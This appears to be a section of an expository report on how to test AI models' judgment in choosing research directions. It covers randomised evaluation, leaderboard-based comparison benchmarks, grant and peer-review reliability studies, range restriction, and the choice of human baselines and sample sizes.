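Ines can learn a good deal without running everything if she lets chance decide what to run. Suppose she and the model disagree about the next experiment on ten occasions, and each time she flips a coin to decide whose choice to carry out. The tester can then estimate how well the model's choices would have done if she had followed all of them:

*V* = (1/*n*) × the sum of (outcome / probability)

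Here *n* is the number of decisions, and the sum covers only those in which Ines ran the option the model chose. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the probability is the chance that this option had of being run.

Suppose the coin picks the model's choice five times and three of those experiments succeed. Each success counts as 1/0.5 = 2, so *V* = (1/10) × (2 + 2 + 2) = 0.6. Dividing by 0.5 makes up for the model's choices that go untested, which are half of them on average. If two of Ines's five experiments succeed, the same formula gives her 0.4.

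Ten decisions are far too few to trust that difference. Its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.44, more than twice the 0.2 lead. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 200 disagreements.

The tester can roughly halve that number by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. If the coin had picked the model seven times and six of those experiments had succeeded, the original formula would give 1.2, which is impossible for a success rate. The new one would give 6/7, or 0.86. It is slightly biased in small samples but usually more precise.

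The coin doesn't have to be fair. If Ines is willing to follow the model only a fifth of the time, each success from the model's choices counts as five. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends on fewer experiments. If the model's true success rate is 60%, matching the precision of a fair coin with the original formula takes about three times as many decisions.

The method fails completely if Ines always follows her own choice. Suppose the model agrees with her on six of ten decisions, and four of those six experiments succeed. The formula gives 0.4 because it counts the four disagreements as failures, even though nobody ran the model's choices. If all four of those untested choices would have succeeded, the model's success rate would be 0.8. From the notebook, we can tell only that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.8, and more decisions of the same kind would not narrow that range.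 Dividing by the six agreements gives 67%, but that is the success rate of experiments that Ines and the model both chose.

The missing condition, which statisticians call overlap, is that every option the model might choose must have some chance of being run. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes a strict form of overlap when estimating a single value from selective data. It also assumes that, given the recorded information, whether an outcome is visible does not depend on what the outcome would have been. Flipping a coin to decide which option to run guarantees both conditions.

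If no coin was flipped, a tester might try to estimate the probabilities from old records. If Ines tested damp greenhouses for fungus 70% of the time and dry ones 30% of the time, the tester could use those figures in the formula. But if she was more likely to run the test when the soil smelled musty, and musty soil more often had fungus, the tests she ran would find fungus more often than the ones she skipped would have. If she never recorded the smell, no calculation can correct for it. For cases where decision makers know more than the records show, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

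The difficulty is that the data come from "the very decision system we seek to improve", as D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. He describes statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for this setting and tried on criminal justice data. Such methods can use old data more efficiently, but they cannot replace an experiment that had no chance of being run.

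Randomising also creates practical problems. Ines may work harder on her own choice than on the model's, so where possible the work should be done by somebody who does not know whose choice it was. Each experiment also changes what she decides next, so if the tester measures success at the end of the season, the model's choice in March gets credit or blame for everything she did afterwards. Measuring each result soon after the experiment ends avoids this, but may miss the experiment's longer-term value.

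People will probably accept a coin flip most readily when two options seem about equally good, as in funding lotteries. If the tester randomizes only those close decisions, the estimate applies only to them. To learn about clear disagreements as well, the tester has to give the less popular option at least a small chance of being run.

### Records in which several options ran

Some records, such as Taste-Bench's parallel attempts at the same task, already contain results for competing options. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards, which list different methods' scores on the same benchmark. It built 11,488 pairs of ideas from leaderboards for language tasks, removed the results from the descriptions and asked models which idea had scored higher.

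A small model trained on about 10,600 of these pairs got 77.1% of the remaining 869 right, while GPT-5, without this training, got 61.1%. As in Taste-Bench, a model had to answer correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Mule and colleagues then tried 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. GPT-5 fell by 15 points to 46.0%, so these pairs were probably harder. The trained model fell by 31 points to 45.7%, which erased its lead. Other versions of it reached up to 49%, and one scored 67% on a test set from Wen and colleagues, so some of the skill carries over. But much of the 77% probably reflects knowledge of what works on language benchmarks.

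Leaderboard scores also depend on things other than the quality of the idea. A method from 2023 may beat one from 2019 because it started from a larger model or had more computing power for tuning. Newer methods usually score higher, so guessing which idea is newer can help a model pick the winner. One trained version justified some choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

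The biggest gap is that researchers rarely publish the ideas they abandoned. Suppose a field tries 100 treatments for seedling disease, and only the 30 that work appear on a leaderboard. A model might recognise every treatment that fails but be unable to rank the ones that succeed. It would pick the better treatment in only half the published pairs, though it could raise Ines's success rate from 30% to 100%. A model that could rank the successes but not recognise the failures would do very well on the leaderboard and help her much less. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to shortlist ideas, but acknowledge that they have not yet measured how well this would work in practice.

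Complete logs from automated research keep the failures, but they are distorted in other ways. Foster and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier searches, in which both programs had been run. They labelled a program as better if it led to the higher score after further changes, so a program that scored poorly at first could still be labelled better. As they acknowledge, more of the search effort had gone to programs that scored well early, which gave those programs more chances to reach a high score.

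This effect can be strong. Suppose two directions are equally promising and each gets one attempt. The early leader then gets nine more attempts, while the other gets only one more. The trailing direction can end up ahead only if its extra attempt is the best of all twelve, which happens 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, the early leader will be labeled better, even though neither direction was better. Comparing the directions after the same number of attempts would avoid this.

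In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,653 of their own experiments, including ones that made performance worse. The experiments cover nine settings in training and running language models. In the selection test, a model predicted the results of 16 candidate changes, and its picks were the three it ranked highest. The researchers already had results for all 16, so they could score any selection.

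They measured selection regret, which is the gain from the best candidate in the pool minus the gain from the best of the three picked. If the best of 16 soil treatments raises seedling survival by 12 points and the best of Ines's three picks raises it by 9, her regret is 3 points. Her regret would be zero if her picks included the best treatment. Unlike a win rate, regret is smaller when the picks narrowly miss the best option than when all three are useless.

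The table shows average regret across five settings where Wang and colleagues trained small language models from scratch. The unit is bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| How the three candidates were picked | Average regret |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0111 |
| By copying results of the most similar past experiments | 0.0046 |
| By Claude Opus 5, without past results | 0.0025 |
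| By Claude Opus 5, with past results from the other settings | 0.0012 |

In one case, Claude's prediction was much more accurate than the copying approach's. Several past experiments had improved results by using versions of a training method called Muon, so the copying approach predicted a gain of 0.018 from one such version in a new setting. But that setting already used Muon, and the change made performance worse by 0.036. Claude had predicted a drop of 0.035 without seeing any past results.

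The smaller differences in regret are harder to interpret because each result depends partly on luck. When Wang and colleagues trained the same standard model several times with different random starting values, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.005. With that much noise, a candidate that is truly better by 0.0013 (the difference between the last two rows) would beat its rival only 57% of the time if each ran once. The team averaged over 200 random divisions of the candidates into pools, but these reuse the same 71 experiments in each setting, so averaging doesn't remove the luck in each result. In one setting, past results reduced regret by 78%, but that was a fall of only 0.0007.

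The evidence for the broader pattern is better. Claude had much lower regret than random selection in all five settings. Past results also improved its ranking of the full set of candidates in all five, and in three the improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain. The study includes no human choices. Adding them would be fairly easy because the results already exist, but the experts would have to be people who had not seen those results.

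Building such a collection is expensive. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $516,000 at the price Wang and colleagues assume. A typical experiment costs $127, whereas having Claude assess 16 candidates costs about $6. A laboratory that keeps its failed experiments can therefore test many models against them later, provided each model predates the results or has had no access to them.

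### Slow directions and large programmes

A short trial may favor the worse direction when the better one takes longer to show its advantage. Suppose that after three weeks 90% of Ines's seedlings are alive in steamed soil and 80% in soil with the biological fungicide. By week twelve, the fungus has spread back into the steamed soil and survival there is 65%, compared with 78% in the soil with the fungicide. A tester who stopped after three weeks would conclude that steaming was better.

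Automated tests are prone to this mistake because they are practical only when runs are short. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each idea on one task 25 minutes of training, so a method that improves slowly but finishes ahead would have lost. The benchmark in which Foster and colleagues ran every candidate has a similar limit, because it always kept the program with the best immediate score. It shows how much an agent can gain from good short-term choices, but a model that planned several steps ahead might do better than this.

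The tester can check the short trials by continuing a random sample of them to the end. If the early winner also wins the full trial in 14 out of 20 pairs, the short-trial labels are right about 70% of the time. Even a judge who always picked the long-term winner would then score only about 70% against those labels.

The largest decisions cannot be checked this way. Ines cannot spend the same year on both the fungus and storage rot, and a company cannot retrain its largest model with every design it rejected. Randomising across many laboratories could show whether one kind of programme does better on average, but not what Ines's laboratory would have found. The tests with results for every option therefore mostly cover small, quick decisions. The prompting projects were meant to fit into three months, Foster and colleagues gave their agent one day on a single chip, and the models that Wang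 and colleagues trained from scratch were tiny by current standards.

A tester can still find out whether a model's advantage depends on the size of the decision. Suppose the model beats the experts by 10 points on experiments that take an hour, 6 points on those that take a day and 1 point on those that take a week. This trend would give Ines little reason to let the model choose her next year of work, even though its overall average might look impressive.

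## What studies of grant panels and peer review have found

Funding bodies and scientific conferences chose between research directions long before anyone tested AI models on the task, and they faced similar difficulties. Experts disagree, a rejected project may never happen, and it can take years to learn what a funded one was worth. Researchers have measured how often two groups of experts agree and how well their scores predict later results. These measurements help testers judge whether a model that scores 60% is doing badly or about as well as people do.

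### When two committees judge the same work

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that both committees finished reviewing 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

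*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know about the experiment. The two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had each accepted as many papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35.1%. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and the rate falls to 16.0% without the disagreements in which a committee had marked its own decision as one that could go the other way. But the committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

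The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but they accepted fewer than a quarter, so a program that rejected every submission would also have matched about 77% of their decisions. A better test is to take one paper that the first committee accepted and one that it rejected, and guess which is which from the second committee's decisions, choosing at random if it treated both alike. At the 2021 rates, the guess would be right 67% of the time. Co-authors did no better when Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them to rank papers they had written together, disagreeing about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time.

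Studies of grant panels usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals and not from who happened to read them. It equals the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, typically has three reviewers score each application before any discussion. In a random sample of 2,076 applications, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer. Averaging several reviewers raises it:

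reliability of *k* reviewers = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.34 and three reviewers, this gives a reliability of 0.61. Figures elsewhere are similar. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 for one reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, depending on the funder. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several reliabilities near 0.2 for one reviewer, but also one of 0.80 from a study that modelled more of the review process.

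A correlation can be turned into something closer to a win rate. If scores follow a normal distribution, two judges whose scores have a correlation of *r* put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The NIH figures then give these rates of agreement with a panel of three reviewers:

| Who is compared with the panel | Pairs put in the same order |
|---|---|
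| One other reviewer | 65% |
| Another panel of three | 71% |
| Someone who knew the average view of all possible reviewers | 78% |

Baig and colleagues estimated 77% agreement for the experts in TASTE, which is high by this standard but unsurprising because they had removed the doubtful judgments.

Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers would not reduce disagreement much. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Reviewers with a duty to read in depth disagreed about 6% less. Neither difference comes from an experiment, so both could have other causes. For example, funders may send experts the applications that are hardest to judge.

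### Telling good proposals from excellent ones

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers in their scores or written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

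But these applications were unusual because NIH had funded all 25, some immediately and the others after revision, as Hamilton explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018). Erosheva and colleagues argue that including only funded applications could by itself produce the result. When proposals are similar in quality, they differ by little compared with the reviewers' errors, so reliability falls even if reviewers judge just as carefully. In their own NIH sample, the estimated reliability dropped to exactly zero once they kept less than the best 69% of applications.

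That demonstration exaggerates the effect, because Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications using the same scores they then tested for agreement. Some applications reached the top only because their reviewers happened to be generous. Selecting by average score also removes most of the variation between averages but leaves the disagreement among reviewers of the same application. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top half gives an estimated reliability of zero, even though new reviewers reading the same applications would have a reliability of about 0.24.

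Earlier reviewers had already selected the applications that Pier and colleagues studied. If the 25 applications came from the top 18% of an earlier panel's scores, the expected reliability under the same assumptions is about 0.21. Pier and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.14. The narrow range of quality therefore probably explains some of the lack of agreement, but not all of it. NIH staff had also chosen among the well-scored applications, which would have narrowed the range further.

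Other evidence also shows that reviewers have trouble agreeing on the best submissions. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed some of the same papers. Of these, one committee picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with 3 in common. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. A model that cannot rank the finalists in a grant competition may therefore be no worse than the experts at that task, even if the experts easily beat it on the full set of applications.

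Discussion makes reviewers agree more with others on their panel, but not with reviewers on other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports scores from several panels that reviewed overlapping sets of applications. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels.

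After adjusting NeurIPS 2014 review scores for how harsh each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the remaining variation to qualities on which reviewers agreed and half to individual opinion. The average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should then have had a correlation of 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another. A tester who measures agreement should therefore get the second opinion from someone who did not join the first discussion.

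### Whether scores predict later work

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. Researchers have compared reviewers' scores with what later happened to the work to learn whether reviewers recognise promising work.

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* cites several studies that found that review scores predict later impact. One of these, Li and Agha (2015), linked 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 to the publications, citations and patents that followed. Among grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, those with scores one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers therefore seemed to know something that the applicants' track records did not reveal.

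Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained 0.8% of the variation in citations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. When one grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

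The narrow range of scores weakens this correlation, an effect known as range restriction. Let *r* be the correlation between scores and later results among all applicants, and let *s* be the standard deviation of scores among the observed applicants divided by that among all applicants. Then:

correlation among those observed = *rs* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*s*²)

If scores are normally distributed and only the top 20% receive funding, *s* is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants then falls to 0.26 among those funded, although the reviewers' judgment is the same.

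The effect can be larger in practice. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, describe a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed to choose trainee pilots. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. The formula would have predicted 0.34 for that group. It assumes that the result is continuous, whereas pilots either completed the course or did not.

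Range restriction only partly explains the difference between the two NIH studies. Fang and colleagues removed a quarter of the grants, but NIH had already removed most applications before either study began. Applied to their correlation of 0.09, the formula gives about 0.19 for all applicants, which is still weak.

The two studies differ mainly in what they report. Fang and colleagues also found an average relationship, in which each percentile point worse in score went with about 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference would mean 96 fewer citations, a third of the average of 291 for grants in the full data. Some of this may reflect the year of the award, because both scores and citation counts changed over time. But citations per grant had a standard deviation of 574. On the rough assumption that citations are normally distributed, the better-scored of two grants ten points apart would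 receive more citations only about 55% of the time. Such scores can help NIH over thousands of grants, but they would help Ines little in choosing between two projects.

The projects also changed after reviewers scored them. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4%. About 15% of the funded applications were chosen over others with better scores, usually because staff saw something promising in them. This makes the panel's scores look less predictive than they are. NIH also cut budgets and shortened projects more when scores were worse, which makes the scores look more predictive than they are. Staff and applicants could fix weaknesses that the reviewers pointed out, so the publications came from a different plan than the one the panel scored. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that nobody has properly tested whether NIH's scores predict success.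 A proper test would require funding random applications from the whole range of scores and leaving the projects unchanged.

Because of range restriction, a test on funded grants alone can make a model look clearly better than an equally good panel. For example, the model's and the panel's scores might each have a correlation of 0.5 with later results among all applicants, and 0.5 with each other. Among the fifth of applicants that the panel scored highest, the panel's correlation with later results would fall to 0.26, but the model's only to 0.38. The panel's falls further because the panel has already used most of its information in choosing the grants.

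### Learning from rejected work

Rejected papers are easier to track than rejected grants, since the research already exists and the authors can publish it elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them. The most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Reviewers' scores had a correlation with later citations (on a logarithmic scale) of 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.05 among the accepted papers, and the latter is consistent with no relationship. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

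Range restriction again explains some of this contrast. The accepted papers came from roughly the top quarter of scores, so they differed less in score than the rejected ones. If reviewers were equally good at both ends, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond, by the formula, to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, which gives moderate support to Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion. The 584 papers they could not find are also a problem because many probably never appeared and received no citations.

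Acceptance also brings a paper readers, so accepted papers might collect more citations even if the committee had chosen at random. In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS accepted a paper sent to two committees if either wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. The same conference therefore included 99 papers that both committees had chosen and 199 that only one had chosen. Both groups had the benefit of acceptance, so if the first group had more influence, the difference would reflect the committees' judgment.

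A grant changes the result that reviewers are trying to predict. Suppose two projects are equally promising, and each has a 50% chance of success with a grant and a 30% chance without one. A panel funds one of them by tossing a coin. The probability that the funded project succeeds and the other fails is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the probability of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Among pairs in which exactly one project succeeds, the panel therefore appears to have picked the better one 70% of the time. A model that preferred the other project in each pair would appear to be right 30% of the time.

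Researchers can estimate the effect of a grant by comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. These applicants have almost the same scores, so a jump in later output at the line is probably due to the grant. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this method on NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. A standard research grant or a postdoctoral fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7% for research grants and 20% for fellowships.

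These effects are small, possibly because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the studies compare an NIH grant with the next best source of funding, and understate the effect of a grant compared with no funding at all. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied whole research areas in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, using quirks in NIH's rules that gave some areas more money than others. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by private companies.

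Neither study measures how well reviewers choose. Comparing applicants near the funding line shows how a grant affects them, but the effect may differ for the strongest or weakest applicants. A tester can still use the applicants near the line to check whether a model adds anything to the panel's scores. Because the panel rated them almost equally, the tester can rank the funded ones by the model's predictions and see whether those with higher rankings did better, then repeat this for the unfunded ones. Keeping the groups separate stops the effect of the money from counting for or against the model.

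A partial lottery allows a wider comparison. In the version Pier's team suggested, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder then draws the winners at random from the rest. *Research Funding* argues that NIH should use such a system because reviewers can barely rank the applications in the top 20%. Fang and colleagues report that New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

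In a funding lottery, comparing winners with losers measures the effect of the money for everyone in the draw, not just for applicants near a funding cutoff. To also test judgment, the funder can ask the panel and the model to rank the eligible proposals before the draw and keep the rankings sealed. The winners are a random sample of the eligible proposals, which removes the selective labels problem within that group.

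For example, a funder might choose 60 of 120 eligible proposals by lottery. If 15 of the 30 winners in the top half of the model's ranking succeed, compared with 9 of the 30 in the bottom half, the success rates differ by 20 percentage points. The standard error is about 12 points, so the funder would need several rounds to be confident that the ranking predicts success. Even then, the result would not cover proposals that reviewers removed before the lottery, which might include unusual ideas they failed to appreciate.

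### How reviewers treat novel ideas

It is hard to tell from ordinary grant records whether reviewers are unfair to novel ideas, because funders match proposals to reviewers. If unusual proposals go to harsher or less expert reviewers, the proposals' low scores may have little to do with novelty. To avoid this problem, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a university grant competition and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

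The low scores for novelty in the experiment were not necessarily mistakes, since highly novel projects may fail more often. But when a test uses expert scores as labels, the experts may mark down a model's proposal for being unusual, and specialists in the subject may mark it down further.

In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers scored each paper's quality and also stated whether it was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The two committees agreed less on these originality ratings than on quality, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.55. Among accepted papers, however, the originality ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, compared with 0.05 for the quality scores and 0.25 for the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. A tester who kept only the question with the most agreement would therefore have discarded the two better predictors. Cortes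 and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite.

### AI in grant and paper selection

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, warns that past human decisions are a poor standard for testing how well AI models select papers, because human reviews may be biased. People's ratings of the AI's reviews can also be unreliable, because style can sway raters and authors may prefer reviews that favour their own work.

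A model trained on past decisions can also match them better than experts do without having better judgment, as may have happened in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*. Going by the NIH figures, a model that had learned reviewers' average view perfectly would agree with a three-person panel on 78% of pairs, compared with 65% for a single expert. It would also have learned any prejudice against novelty that reviewers share.

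Some developers rely on features of papers that software can check. Hullman found 23 recent papers that linked such features to the quality of research. The features include whether the code reproduces the reported numbers, whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the results survive changes to the analysis and whether they are statistically significant. Hullman accepts automated checks for basic integrity, such as finding fake citations or results that nobody can reproduce from the authors' own data. She objects to treating the other features as measures of scientific value. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the one it replaced, so a filter for accuracy would have rejected it. Researchers would also learn to satisfy the checks and might neglect work that software cannot measure, such as improving theory.

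Most of these features are little help in choosing a direction, because they exist only once the work is finished. Ines's proposal for a soil trial has no results to reproduce. A system could check whether she fully describes her planned analysis, but that wouldn't show whether the trial matters to growers.

The 2021 NeurIPS papers that two committees reviewed would make a better test of an AI reviewer than a single set of decisions. Both committees' reviews are public for every one of these papers that the conference accepted. A tester can treat the model as a third committee and check whether it agrees with each human committee as often as they agree with each other. The set leaves out most of the papers that both committees rejected, so agreement will be lower than it was across all submissions, but this applies to the model and the people alike. Leakage is a harder problem, because a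 current model may have read the reviews and will probably know which papers became famous. A conference that repeated the experiment could avoid this by recording the model's scores before it published any decisions.

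## Setting the human baseline and the sample size

Reviewers disagree so much about research that whether a model beats experts can depend on which experts it is compared with. Going by the NIH figures, a single reviewer orders 65% of pairs of proposals the same way as a panel, and a second panel orders 71% the same way. A model that scored 68% would therefore do better than a single reviewer but worse than a second panel. Testers have to decide which human baseline the model must beat, and then collect enough decisions to tell whether it does.

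### Which expert the model has to beat

Suppose a tester recruits plant pathologists to answer questions from Ines's notebook. Specialists in root disease will probably do best on questions about the seedling deaths, but they may be less helpful in deciding whether to study storage rot instead. Hall and Myers set a very high bar by using Snyder's highly cited papers, since a model that lost to those papers might still beat most political scientists.

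An expert who gets ten minutes and a one-page summary can give only a first impression. If the model may search the literature while the pathologists answer from memory, part of its lead comes from the search. Giving both sides the same page is better for comparing their judgment, but letting both use their normal tools better predicts what Ines would gain from the model, since she has access to a library.

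Pay matters too. A flat fee rewards people for finishing quickly, while a bonus for each correct answer gives them a reason to think.

The tester must also decide how to combine the experts. Suppose five pathologists answer the same nine questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

| Human baseline | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The average pathologist | 60% |
| The majority vote of all five | 68% |
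| Whoever scored highest on these nine questions | 78% |
| Whoever scored highest on an earlier set of questions | 60% |

A model that is right 70% of the time beats the average pathologist and the majority vote but seems to lose to the best of the five pathologists, who scores 78%. All five are equally skilled, so the best one's lead over the others is luck. If some pathologists really are better than others, choosing the best one on an earlier set of questions will tend to pick out a stronger pathologist without rewarding luck on the test itself.

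The right baseline depends on whom the model would replace. If Ines usually asks whichever colleague is free, she should compare the model with her colleagues' average score. A growers' association that decides by committee should compare it with the committee's majority vote. A company that wants to know whether to overrule its best researcher needs that researcher's score, and should name the person before the test.

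### An early comparison on 45 pairs

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) show how much the baseline matters in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, although newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used. They took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the stated cut-off of their main model, GPT-4.1. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds.

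The system combined GPT-4.1, trained further on the 6,000 pairs, with an agent that searched for earlier papers and summarised them in full. It got 77% of the test pairs right. GPT-4.1 with the same search but without the extra training got 51.9%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. However, as in Taste-Bench, an answer counted only if the model chose the same idea when the order was swapped, so inconsistent answers may have hidden some skill in GPT-4.1.

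For the human baseline, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system on 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues also used the same 45 pairs to pick the highest-scoring researcher on each topic, and these five together got 27 right (60.0%).

About two-thirds of the experts had published on the topic they judged, and the rest had read widely on it. But they spent only nine minutes on each answer, hardly enough to read one paper, while the system could retrieve 15 papers for every search. The system had also been trained on 6,000 pairs with known results. The experts had no such practice, although they could draw on experience from their careers.

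Wen and colleagues paid each expert a flat $50, roughly $37 an hour at the average pace. The students who checked the data earned $5 per example, lost $3 for each mistake they made and gained $3 for each one they caught in someone else's work. The experts might have scored higher if their pay had also depended on accuracy.

One scoring rule favoured the experts. A system got credit for a pair only if it gave the right answer in both orders, while the experts answered each pair once. Under this rule, a system that is consistent on 80% of pairs and right on three-quarters of those scores 60%. With half credit for each inconsistent pair, it would score 70%.

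Wen and colleagues call the 60.0% a ceiling for human performance, but picking the top scorers after the fact would have produced a higher score even from people guessing at random. If five people answer nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them gets 69% right on average. The experts' best scores were lower, probably because they tended to make the same mistakes, and picking the best of five similar sets of answers raises the score only slightly.

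The experts' agreement was also weaker than the reported figure suggests. Each expert matched the majority on 75.1% of answers, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, so even five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time.

The 45 pairs were probably harder than the rest. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and if they had been typical of the full test, the system would have had only about a 4% chance of scoring 29 or lower. If someone picked the pairs for their difficulty, the comparison between the system and the experts depends on who found them difficult. Wen and colleagues also report that mathematically complex ideas often misled the experts but not the system. They tested this on pairs where the more complex idea had lost. Preferring complexity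 can only lower accuracy on such pairs, so the test can't show whether that preference is a poor guide overall.

### Stress tests and unpublished ideas

As with leaderboards, a system could take the obvious shortcut of picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. It slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on its choices.

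Wen and colleagues then had a language model compare ideas the system preferred with ideas it didn't and suggest 500 possible biases, of which they tested 289. For each one, they split the test pairs by whether the suspected bias would lead to the right answer. The system's average accuracy was 81.3% on the pairs where it would and 68.5% on the pairs where it would not. They cleared a suspected bias if accuracy on the pairs where it would not was at least 62%, a threshold they chose themselves, and 255 of the 289 passed. The 13-point average drop suggests that the system relies on some of these features. Some may be legitimate clues, since a more specialised method often does work better on the task it was designed for. Accuracy of 68.5% on pairs where the clue points to the wrong answer still suggests that the system uses more than a few simple rules.

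A last test used 35 unpublished human and AI ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues' work on prompting. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline method and was right in 21 of the 33 cases without a tie, or 63.6%. Using unpublished ideas largely rules out leakage, but the test is small enough that the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. The score also needs to be compared with that of always predicting a win for the baseline, which would have been 67% if 22 of the 33 ideas had lost.

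### What a gap of seven pairs can establish

The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs out of 45. Because both sides answered the same questions, only the pairs on which exactly one of them was right can separate them. If the two sides are equally good, each of those pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Several splits are consistent with the published scores:

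| Only the system right | Only the experts right | Chance of a split this lopsided if the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 14 | 7 | 19% |
| 23 | 16 | 34% |

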